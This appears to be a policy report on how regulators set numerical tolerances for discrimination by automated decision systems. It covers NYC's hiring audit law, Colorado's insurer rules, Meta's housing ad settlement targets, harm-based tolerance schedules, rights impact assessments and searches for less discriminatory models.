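New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out how to calculate the impact ratios in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The audit compares groups using the sex and race categories in the workforce report that the EEOC now proposes to abolish. A full audit contains up to 23 impact ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two.

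For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, as under the federal rule. Many tools only produce a score, and the employer decides later whom to interview. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* describes the calculation for these tools:

1. The auditor finds the median score of the full sample.
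2. For each group, the auditor calculates the scoring rate, which is the share of people who score above that median.
3. Dividing each group's scoring rate by the highest group's gives the impact ratio.

The DCWP first proposed comparing groups' average scores instead, a measure that a vendor could easily have manipulated. If two groups average 50 and 38 points, the ratio is 0.76. Adding 100 points to everyone's score changes nobody's rank but raises the ratio to 0.92. The share of each group scoring above the median depends only on rank, so the added points wouldn't change it.

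But few employers interview everyone above the median. In the earlier example of two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves 0.31 standard deviations apart, about 56% of group A and 44% of group B score above the common median, so the published impact ratio would be 0.78. An employer who interviewed only the top 5% of group A, and applied the same cut-off to group B, would select 2.6% of group B, and the actual ratio would be 0.51. The median method can also miss a gap completely. If half of each group scores above the median, the published ratio is 1.0, even if those people all score 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. An employer who interviews only people with scores above 0.8 would then interview nobody from group B.

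Auditors may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, that could be as many as 199 people, which is enough to detect a large gap. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the summary must then justify the omission and give the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. A reader can therefore calculate the missing ratio. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown, and the city's guidance does not allow auditors to infer missing race data from names.

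The rule sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 may keep using it under Local Law 144, as long as the audit is recent and the summary is public. The city can fine employers for skipping the audit, the publication or the required notice to candidates, but not for the ratio itself. A rejected applicant could still cite the published figure in a discrimination claim under another law. That possibility gives employers some reason to care about the result, but also to argue that Local Law 144 doesn't cover their tool.

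### Colorado's unfinished test for insurers

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. On 27 September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for such discrimination. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) summarises the rule's background. Life insurers rarely know their applicants' race, so the draft required them to estimate it with BIFSG, the method based on first names, surnames and addresses.

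In the test of approvals, which Troutman Pepper (2023) quotes, the insurer first checked whether approval rates differed between groups by a statistically significant amount. If they did, further testing was required only if the difference was 5 percentage points or more. A similar procedure covered premiums per $1,000 of insurance.

Combining the two checks means that a large insurer would not have to investigate a gap that is statistically significant but trivial, and a small insurer would not have to investigate a gap that could easily be due to chance. The 5-point trigger is much stricter than the four-fifths rule when approval rates are high. If an insurer approves 90% of white applicants, another group's approval rate reaches Colorado's trigger when it falls to 85%, but it doesn't fail the four-fifths rule until it falls below 72%.

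The order of the checks favours insurers with little data, though. An insurer that approved 180 of 200 applicants in one group and 169 of 200 in another would have a gap of 5.5 points, but it could stop there because the gap would not be statistically significant. Errors in inferred race can also hide a gap. At the error rates Xin and colleagues found in North Carolina, an actual gap of 7 points would appear as roughly 4.5 and fall below the trigger, assuming the errors were unrelated to approval. A regulator who knew the size of this error could lower the trigger to compensate.

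The draft never became law. By July 2024 the discussion had moved to a draft from the life insurers' trade association, the American Council of Life Insurers. In its comments on that version, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) supported Colorado's general aim and offered suggestions on how to design the data tests. A separate governance rule requires insurers to document how they oversee such models. The Division extended it from life insurers to car and health insurers in October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

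The governance rule requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in an annual report. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* waived that item for life insurers because the Division had not yet adopted any testing rules. A later amendment extended the waiver to car and health insurers, and ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that it lasts until the Division adopts testing rules for each type of insurance. Five years after the statute, Colorado insurers must keep records of how they govern their models, but no rule specifies how large a gap would call for a closer look.

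### Meta's binding targets

In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice accused Meta of violating the Fair Housing Act, partly because its algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex to decide which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to a settlement, which the department filed with its complaint. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. More importantly, Meta promised in the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) to build a "variance reduction system" and to meet numerical targets with it.

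Variance here has nothing to do with the statistical term. It compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, weighted by how many they saw. For each group g:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience(g) − share of actual impressions(g)|

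An impression is one showing of the advertisement to one user. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the impressions from women to men to remove the gap. Assuming equal numbers of men and women on Facebook, the French mechanic's advertisement whose viewers were 6% women had a variance of about 44%.

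The settlement did not fix the targets. It gave the two sides until December 2022 to agree on them, with monthly meetings about what Meta's system could achieve, and the whole settlement would have lapsed if they had failed. The numbers therefore probably reflect what Meta's engineers thought they could deliver more than any judgement about how much disparity is tolerable. In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta set out targets that rose in three steps during 2023. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, the share that had to stay within each limit, and the share that did, were:

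| Limit | Target, April 2023 | Result | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets were slightly lower when they also covered smaller advertisements, down to 300 impressions. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the cause and fix it. After two misses in a row, the Justice Department could start a dispute procedure and eventually ask the court for a remedy.

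Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice. The results above come from Guidehouse's first and fifth reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024). Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied, so their exact match with Meta's own figures offers limited reassurance.

Guidehouse also found that the results could depend heavily on how Meta inferred race. Meta assigned a user to a racial group when the estimated probability exceeded 50%. In a test with invented data, 96% of advertisements stayed within the 10% limit at that threshold, but only 59.5% did at a 60% threshold. The effect on real advertisements may be smaller because many of the invented ones were close to the limits. However, Meta was meeting its race targets by only a few points. Guidehouse accepted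 the 50% threshold because it is common practice.

### What the targets left open

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying advertisements. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it, and in 15 of those pairs the system brought it below 5%. Outsiders can't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated them from the average of the advertisements with the system on, which was bound to make the variance of those advertisements look smaller. But the change was visible even without this baseline, as the share of Black viewers for a hair product advertisement fell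 from 60–65% to 43–44%.

The system improved the metric but had drawbacks for the people it was meant to help. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less. Lawyers call this levelling down, and the settlement's formula permits it because it measures only how impressions are divided. The loss was avoidable, since the researchers found that splitting an advertisement's budget reached more people in every group at lower cost than Meta's system.

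The formula counts impressions, so showing an advertisement to one user many times counts the same as showing it to many users once. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) gives the example of an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, which has a variance of zero. The formula also protects small groups poorly. Suppose Black users make up 8% of the eligible audience and an advertisement reaches none of them, with their share of impressions going to white users. The variance is 8%, which is within the looser limit, although the impact ratio would be zero.

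The targets also count every advertisement equally, so Meta could have met them while leaving its largest advertisements unchanged. The race target allowed 19% of advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues estimated that the largest 19% of a sample of 32,867 political advertisements on Meta's platforms accounted for 79% of all impressions. They don't show that Meta left its largest advertisements unchanged, but they recommend separate targets for small and large advertisers to prevent this.

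Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements in October 2023, according to its announcement, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). No targets applied to these advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labelled their hair advertisement as a job or credit offer, 55–60% of its viewers were Black, much closer to the result without the system. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, but the result suggests that the binding targets contributed to the system's effect.

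Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Guidehouse should have filed five more reports by then, but the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists none after the fifth. Neither side appears to have announced how the agreement ended or whether Meta has kept the system running. The department had turned against disparate impact enforcement by then, so it had little reason to ask for an extension.

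### The same tool under all four measures

The hiring tool in the worked example selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 380 of 1,000 from group B. Applying each formula to these figures shows how much the choice of formula matters. For Meta's formula, the applicants count as the eligible audience and the people selected count as the actual audience.

| Measure | Result for the tool | What would follow |
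|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio of 0.76, below 0.8 | The employer has to show that the tool is job-related |
| Local Law 144 | Ratio of 0.76 | The employer publishes it |
| Colorado draft | Significant gap of 12 points, above 5 | The company runs further tests |
| Meta settlement | Variance of 6.8%, within the 10% limit but not the 5% limit | The tool counts towards one target and against another |

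Meta's measure makes the gap look smallest because it counts how many selections would have to move from one group to another to close it, 60 of 880. A company that could choose its own formula would have good reason to prefer this one.

A crude formula is acceptable for the first three measures, because a false alarm leads at worst to an explanation, an awkward publication or another round of tests. Someone who prefers case-by-case justification can accept all three, since none of them decides whether a gap is lawful. The Meta targets are harder for such a person to accept, because the company could not justify a gap in a particular advertisement and could only count it among the minority allowed to exceed the limit. Opponents of liability without intent have a stronger objection. Meta's system changes the bids for an advertisement to shift the racial balance of its audience, and the Office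 of Legal Counsel now regards that kind of adjustment as intentional discrimination. Supporters can answer that Meta's ordinary algorithm had already skewed the audience, and that the binding target visibly changed the audience for housing advertisements.

A binding number also needs far more careful drafting than one that serves only as a warning. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on eight targets, a baseline, a method for inferring race and a schedule of outside reviews, but they still weighted an advertisement shown a thousand times the same as one shown a million times.

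## How large a gap is acceptable at different levels of risk?

Most of the numerical thresholds that regulators have set for bias do not vary with the stakes. The four-fifths rule, for example, sets the same limit for a summer job as for a career. It also gives odd results when a system approves nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

### Why one number misfires

A lender that approves 95% of applicants from one group and 80% from another has an impact ratio of 0.84. It passes a four-fifths test, although it refuses the second group four times as often (20% against 5%). An employer that selects 2% of one group and 1% of another has a ratio of 0.5 and clearly fails, but the gap is only one percentage point and the employer rejects nearly everyone in both groups.

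A fixed limit on either the ratio or the difference therefore misfires at the extremes. The table shows how far the second group's selection rate could fall under three possible limits:

| First group's rate | Ratio of at least 0.8 | Difference of at most 5 points | Refusals at most 1.25 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

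In the last row, the employer could reject every applicant from the second group and still comply with either of the last two limits. A regulator could avoid the worst results by applying the ratio to the rarer outcome, which is refusals for the lender and selections for the employer. Both would then fail the ratio test, and the regulator would still need a minimum difference to decide whether the employer's one-point gap is large enough to pursue.

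Chhun and colleagues conclude from the research literature that no group metric has a universal, scientifically grounded tolerance. They think a suitable tolerance depends on the size of the groups, their base rates and the purpose of the model, so they advise firms to consider a gap's size, certainty and practical effects. They also suggest checking whether different groups or a different tolerance would change the conclusion.

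Setting the tolerance in context is sensible advice for a firm's own analysts, but it leaves a supervisor little to enforce, because a firm can usually choose a context that justifies its gap. Regulators can set a limit even without a scientific basis for the exact number. Governments set speed limits in towns by weighing the harm a limit prevents against the burden it imposes, although no experiment shows that 50 km/h is correct. Chhun and colleagues want firms to analyse high-impact models more thoroughly, but they don't suggest how much smaller the permitted gap should be when the stakes are higher.

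### What "risk" should mean

The AI Act puts CV-sorting tools and systems that decide who gets disability benefit in the same high-risk category. A regulator who wants the acceptable gap to depend on the stakes therefore needs to divide that category further.

A gap in percentage points doesn't show how many people it affects. Suppose a benefits agency checks 200,000 honest claimants from group B for fraud and wrongly flags 3% of them, compared with 2% of honest claimants from group A. The gap is one point, and 2,000 more people in group B are wrongly flagged than would be at group A's rate. If a small employer's tool selects 50% of applicants from group A for interviews and 40% of 100 applicants from group B, the gap is ten points, but only ten fewer people in group B get an interview than would at group A's rate.

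The number of people affected is a poor guide on its own, though. The employer's tool is worse for any one person, because it lowers their chance of an interview by ten percentage points, while the agency's system raises their risk by one. And if 2,000 employers of that size buy the same tool, 20,000 people lose an interview, but each employer can see at most ten of them. A regulator should therefore count the people affected across all users of a product.

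A false accusation can also do more lasting damage than missing out on one interview. A rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere, unless other employers use the same software. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay years of benefits, which left many in debt. One of its risk models counted foreign nationality as a warning sign.

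Reviewing flags before payments stop reduces the harm, but it can widen the gap between groups if it works better for one of them. Suppose caseworkers clear 90% of the falsely flagged claimants in group B before any payments stop. The 2,000 extra flags then lead to about 200 stopped payments. But if caseworkers clear 95% in group A, payments stop for 0.1% of honest claimants in group A and 0.3% in group B. Honest claimants in group B were 1.5 times as likely to be flagged but are three times as likely to lose payments, so the regulator needs to measure the gap both before and after the review.

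The tolerance should also apply to the error that does the harm, which in this case is a false flag.

For general-purpose models, Raman and colleagues decline to prescribe outcomes such as an 80% ratio, because developers can't foresee every use. They would instead require companies to disclose information and run evaluations. Regulators could still set a maximum gap, based on harm, for an employer that uses such a model to screen applicants, since the employer knows what it is using the model for.

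### A tolerance schedule and its problems

A regulator could turn these factors into a schedule. The figures below are invented for illustration. The ratio is the higher rate divided by the lower one for whichever outcome is rarer, so 1.25 corresponds to the four-fifths rule.

| Harm | Example | Largest difference | Largest ratio | A system fails if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and soon reversed | Missing a shop's discount offer | 10 points | 2 | Both limits |
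| Serious, with other chances elsewhere | Rejection before a job interview | 5 points | 1.25 | Both limits |
| Grave or hard to undo | A false fraud accusation that stops payments | 0.5 points | 1.1 | Either limit |

If a loan refusal counts as a serious harm, the lender that approves 95% of one group and 80% of the other fails, because its refusal rates differ by 15 points and have a ratio of 4. The employer that selects 2% of one group and 1% of the other passes because it exceeds only the ratio limit. The hiring tool in the worked example fails, with a difference of 12 points and a ratio of 1.32. The fraud system also fails, exceeding both limits with a difference of one point.

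The schedule would still need an allowance for chance. An agency with 1,000 honest claimants in each group might flag two from one group and one from the other, but that ratio of 2 would not be evidence of bias. Strict tolerances also require a lot of data. If a fair system flags about 3% of honest people, an agency would need roughly 20,000 honest people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points. A national benefits agency has that many, but a small employer would have to rely on its vendor's combined data even for the 5-point tolerance.

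Under the AI Act, the provider mostly chooses how large a gap to tolerate. A strict limit burdens the provider, while a lax one harms the people it assesses, which is a good reason not to let the provider choose alone. Standards committees have the expertise but, as Davis and Schmidt argue, no mandate to make contested choices. A legislature or public regulator could set the risk levels and the gap allowed at each after hearing from providers and the people they assess. Each company could then assign its own system to a level, but companies would contest which level applies. A bank might describe a refused loan as a slight harm because the applicant can try a competitor, so an authority would need the power to overrule it.

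A schedule of tolerances could also allow discrimination within those tolerances. If meeting the tolerance were a defence in court, a lender with a gap of 1 point could switch to a slightly more profitable model with a gap of 4 and still be protected. The regulator can remove most of this danger by using the tolerance only to trigger scrutiny and giving no legal protection to those who pass. It can also check whether a gap persists, which the Court of Justice treated as relevant in *Seymour-Smith*. If a tool's small quarterly gaps are due to chance, they should favour each group about equally often, and the probability that they all go against the same group for 12 quarters in a row is about 1 in 2,000. However, companies want a numerical tolerance mainly for legal certainty, and one that only triggers scrutiny gives them much less of it.

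People who oppose liability for unequal outcomes would still object that a trigger encourages balancing outcomes by group. This objection seems weaker for the fraud system than for job selections, because the schedule compares honest claimants with other honest claimants, while groups of job applicants may differ in qualifications.

### Is any gap acceptable?

A more basic objection is that nobody should set a permitted amount of discrimination. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, discusses two versions of this objection, one that fundamental rights leave no room for an acceptable residual impact and the other that benefits elsewhere cannot offset harm to a right. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, similarly wants rights assessments to aim mainly at preventing violations and to take their benchmarks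 from human rights standards.

The usual argument against requiring a gap of zero is that every estimate needs a margin of error. With 1,000 people per group and selection rates near 50%, a perfectly fair tool will show a gap of more than 4.4 percentage points in about one test in 20, and it will rarely show a gap of exactly zero. A zero-gap standard would therefore fail most fair tools as well as unfair ones.

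Chance variation justifies some tolerance, but less than a schedule of fixed tolerances requires. The margin for chance shrinks as data accumulate, to about 0.14 percentage points with a million people per group. A 5-point tolerance does not shrink, so for a very large system, nearly all of it allows real gaps. Regulators who state the margin and the tolerance separately at least show how large a real gap they have chosen to accept.

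The gap that the rights-based view allows also depends on what the right protects. If it protects people only against unjustified disadvantage, a gap in selection rates may not violate it. The obvious tolerance for deliberate unequal treatment is zero.

The ban on offsetting is easier to follow. If the regulator applies each limit separately to each group and each kind of error, an agency can't make up for false accusations against one group by paying that group's other claims faster.

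### How rights assessments grade risk

A fundamental rights impact assessment examines how serious a system's effects could be, but it does not set a permitted gap. Article 27 of the AI Act requires one from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must complete it before they first use a high-risk system. Most private employers are exempt, so the hiring tool in the worked example would usually not need an assessment.

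The duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights applies from 2 December 2027. The European Commission has published a draft questionnaire for these assessments and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 16 November 2026). Once it is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The questions follow Article 27, which requires deployers to describe who the system may affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. Article 27 doesn't require a fairness metric or a limit on the acceptable gap.

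Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) offers a more detailed method for researchers applying for EU funding. The note is advice and is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026), the assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on likelihood, which combines the probability of harm with the share of people exposed to it, and on severity, which combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights.

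Refusing to average the ratings is mathematically sound, because the four levels have an order but nobody has established that the step from low to medium equals the step from high to very high. Suppose system X rates very high for discrimination and low for privacy, and system Y rates high for both. If the levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, X averages 2.5 and Y averages 3, so Y looks worse. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, X averages 4.5 and Y averages 4, so X looks worse, even though the assessor's judgements are the same. Averaging would also let a good privacy rating offset serious discrimination, which human rights lawyers object to.

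Canada's federal government uses a points-based questionnaire to place each automated system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels require more outside review and human involvement. Mantelero's 2024 article criticises this kind of scoring. Canada's levels show that a government can tie duties to risk, but they don't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

The Catalan data protection authority has released free software based on a closely related method from a working group that Mantelero led. Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026) explains that the user gives four risk ratings for each affected right, enters the planned safeguards and gets a recalculated residual risk. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, a guide from a European non-profit law centre,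 has the organisation decide whether to deploy the system after considering the remaining risks and whether they are proportionate. Both methods therefore allow for some remaining risk.

Ratings like these are hard to check. "Medium likelihood of discrimination" can describe almost any system, and two honest assessors may disagree about it. Interviews by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, suggest that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce such risks systematically. A measured gap is easy to check but does not show how much harm it does. Regulators could combine the two by using the rights assessment to determine which row of a tolerance schedule applies, and the audit to test the system against that row.

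### When a tolerance moves to another population

A schedule would apply the same numbers everywhere, but a simulation study, *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, November 2026), gives reason to doubt that this works. The study covers decisions in which location matters, such as lending and insurance. Bad outcomes often cluster in certain neighbourhoods for reasons unrelated to discrimination, such as a weak local job market. If many members of a protected group live there, even a fair lender will refuse that group more often.

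Their measure compares similar people in different neighbourhoods:

1. The auditor removes from each person's recorded merits, such as income, the part that location explains.
2. The auditor matches people whose remaining merits are similar.
3. A pair counts against the system if the person from the neighbourhood with the larger protected share got the bad outcome and the other person did not.
4. Pairs count for more if the two people are very similar or their neighbourhoods are very different.

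The score is:

score = Σ w × |πᵢ − πⱼ| × Δ / Σ w

Here w measures how similar the two people are, π is the estimated share of the protected group in each person's neighbourhood, and Δ is 1 for pairs that count against the system and 0 for all others.

Even a fair system scores above zero on average, because similar people can get different decisions by chance. If two similar people each have an independent 30% chance of refusal, the lender will refuse only the one from the neighbourhood with the higher protected share in 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of cases. If the two neighbourhoods' protected shares differ by 20 points, such pairs add an average of 0.21 × 0.20, or about 0.042, to the score. The average score in the study's fair cities was also about 0.042, but individual cities could be well above or below it.

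Nobody knows for certain whether a real lender is fair, so Jafta and colleagues built artificial cities of 800 residents and made the decisions fair in some and unfair in others. They found the score that only 5% of fair cities without clustering exceeded, then used it as the tolerance for about 500 fair cities with harmless clustering. A regulator that published one number for the whole country would be applying a tolerance in the same way.

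The alternative was to calibrate locally, by fitting a model of a fair system to the city's own decisions. The auditor uses the model to generate 499 alternative sets of decisions for the same residents, scores each set, and flags the real system only if its score is among the highest 5%. Jafta and colleagues tried both methods with exact data on people's merits and the make-up of their neighbourhoods, and again with estimates, which are all a real auditor would have.

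| | Borrowed tolerance | Local calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cities flagged, exact knowledge | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Fair cities flagged, estimates | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair cities flagged, exact knowledge | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Unfair cities flagged, estimates | 27.4% | 22.4% |

Local calibration brings false alarms close to the intended 5%, but the auditor detects fewer unfair cities. An auditor with exact knowledge loses more than a third of the detections. The loss is smaller when the auditor uses estimates, but the auditor then catches only about one unfair city in five. Failing to flag a system is therefore weak evidence that it is fair, as Jafta and colleagues acknowledge. The borrowed tolerance catches more unfair cities partly because it flags more cities overall, including fair ones.

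The borrowed tolerance still flagged many fair cities when samples were larger. With exact knowledge, it flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents, 21.0% with 800 and 17.8% with 1,600. Extra residents reduce the random noise in a city's score but don't change where the protected group lives or where bad outcomes cluster.

Jafta and colleagues picked two cities to illustrate the problem:

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
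|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Average score of a fair system there | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| Locally calibrated limit | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Borrowed limit | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |

An auditor who applied the borrowed limit would wrongly flag City A and wrongly clear City B. The auditor could not judge both cities correctly with any single limit on the score, because City A is fair but scores higher than City B, which is unfair.

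Calibration still requires two human judgements, and Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to make both before anyone looks at the outcomes. One is which people count as comparable, including whether location may count as a merit. They accept charging more for flood insurance where floods are likely, but not lowering someone's credit score because they live in a poor area.

The other choice is how much variation between neighbourhoods a fair system may show. The study sets this allowance by dividing the city into a grid, with a finer grid allowing more local variation. With exact knowledge and a 3 × 3 grid, the auditor flagged 4.4% of fair cities and 46.6% of unfair ones. With a 5 × 5 grid, it flagged 3.2% and 14.6%, because the finer grid allowed for much of the discrimination as well as the harmless clustering. With no allowance for neighbourhoods, it flagged 15.9% of fair cities. More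 data can show that a grid is too coarse, but not which local differences are legitimate.

These results come from simulated cities, and the version with estimates covered only one size of city and one strength of discrimination. Jafta and colleagues also limit their advice to measures computed on spatial data, where they want regulators to standardise the procedure and have the number set separately in each audit. But a plain gap in approval rates could have the same problem, since harmless clustering can widen or narrow it by chance.

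A regulator who still wants a single tolerance for every city could apply it to the amount by which each city's score exceeds its local benchmark. City A's score is 0.0013 above the average for a fair system there, and City B's is 0.0042 above. A tolerance between those two figures would give the right answer in both cities. But whoever defines the benchmark would then decide much of the result, and in a segregated city a generous definition could count inherited disadvantage as ordinary local variation. Jafta and colleagues would therefore have the auditor also report the verdict under a coarser and a finer grid, to show whether it depends on the choice of grid.

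## Can regulators require a search for less discriminatory alternatives?

A regulator could compare a system with others that the company could have used, instead of setting a fixed tolerance. A gap of 12 percentage points might then be acceptable if no other model did the job as well with a smaller gap, while a gap of 4 points might be unacceptable if a model with a gap of 1 was available. American lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. A claimant who finds one can win a disparate impact case at the last of its three steps. A newer proposal would require companies to look for one before they use a model.

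### Why equally accurate models have different gaps

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose the employer in the worked example retrains its tool with slightly different settings and gets a second model:

| | Current tool | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected, group A | 400 of 500 | 385 of 500 |
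| Qualified people selected, group B | 240 of 300 | 255 of 300 |
| Unqualified people selected, group A | 100 of 500 | 95 of 500 |
| Unqualified people selected, group B | 140 of 700 | 145 of 700 |
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 80% | 80% |
| Gap in selection rates | 12 points | 8 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Both models select 880 people, of whom 640 are qualified, so the employer has no business reason to prefer the first. Applicants might have a reason to prefer it, because the second model selects 15 fewer qualified people from group A and 15 more from group B, and its error rates, unlike the first's, are unequal across the groups.

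Whether the second model counts as an alternative depends on the definition. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), looks at overall accuracy and the gap in selection rates, so the second model would count. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. The second model would fail that requirement because it makes 210 mistakes in group A instead of 200.

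### How a search works

1. The company fixes the model's purpose, the measure of accuracy and the smallest loss of accuracy that would matter. It should do this first, because each requirement it adds later removes some rivals, and enough of them would remove all.
2. It generates candidates by changing the input variables, the treatment of missing data or the model's settings. It can also change what the model predicts. Black and colleagues cite research on American tax audits in which predicting the amount of money an audit would recover, instead of whether there was fraud, reduced disparities without any new data.
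3. It measures each candidate on people whose records it did not use for training, and plots accuracy against the gap.
4. It picks the candidate with the smallest gap among those within the accepted loss.
5. It measures the chosen model again on new data.

An invented set of candidates for the hiring tool shows how much depends on the first step:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Chosen if the accepted loss is |
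|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 80.0% | 12 points | |
| P | 80.0% | 8 points | 0 |
| Q | 79.5% | 10 points | Never, since P is better on both counts |
| R | 79.2% | 6 points | 1 point |
| S | 78.1% | 4 points | 2 points |
| T | 74.0% | 1 point | 6 points |

The last step matters because the model that comes out best in a search does so partly by chance. If 100 candidates all had a true gap of 12 points, and chance independently moved each measurement by about 1 point, the smallest measured gap would typically be about 9.5 points.

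Some lenders already search for less discriminatory alternatives. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that lost no more than 1–2% in performance. Other firms searched much less thoroughly, and participants complained that regulators had given them no clear guidance on how to test.

### The case for a duty

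Black and colleagues argue that a company can hardly call its model "necessary" if with reasonable effort it could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups. They would therefore make a reasonable search part of the company's defence, at the second step of a disparate impact case. A rejected applicant has neither the data nor the means to build alternative models, while developers already compare candidate models for accuracy and would only have to record the gap for each one too.

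Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971) that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative with a smaller racial effect. The Supreme Court later said the claimant must prove that such an alternative exists, and Congress wrote that rule into Title VII in 1991. But the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to rescind, still call for an employer that validates a test to look for alternatives.

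Black and colleagues would require four processes: collecting or inferring data on protected groups, testing for disparities before and after launch, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. A company would also have to record why it stopped searching. A company that could not show these processes would fail automatically. Companies that found a gap would have to try to reduce it, which many bias audits do not require.

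A duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives could also suit European law, where a neutral rule that disadvantages a group must be "necessary" to achieve its aim. Chhun and colleagues find that researchers disagree about whether making a system fairer must make it less accurate, and suggest that financial firms could show they have actively tried to improve both fairness and accuracy.

### What can be proved about the best alternative

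Companies often defend a gap by saying that any reduction would cost accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this has to be true. They measure a model's usefulness as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where λ is the weight the company puts on false positives. Group 1 is the group with the higher base rate (BR). A selection with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists exactly when the current model's U is no higher than

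U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ × n₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people. In the worked example, with λ = 1, U* is 1 − min(1,000/800, 1,000/1,200) × 0.2, or 0.83. The hiring tool's U is 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60.

A perfect tool would select 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. Closing that gap would take at least 200 mistakes among the 2,000 applicants, for example by adding 200 unqualified people from group B. Accuracy and equal selection rates therefore have to conflict only above 90% accuracy. The actual tool makes 400 mistakes, which puts it at 80%.

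This shows that a smaller gap is mathematically possible, but it doesn't give the employer a better model, because this selection, like those Bell and colleagues found, relies on knowing in advance who is qualified.

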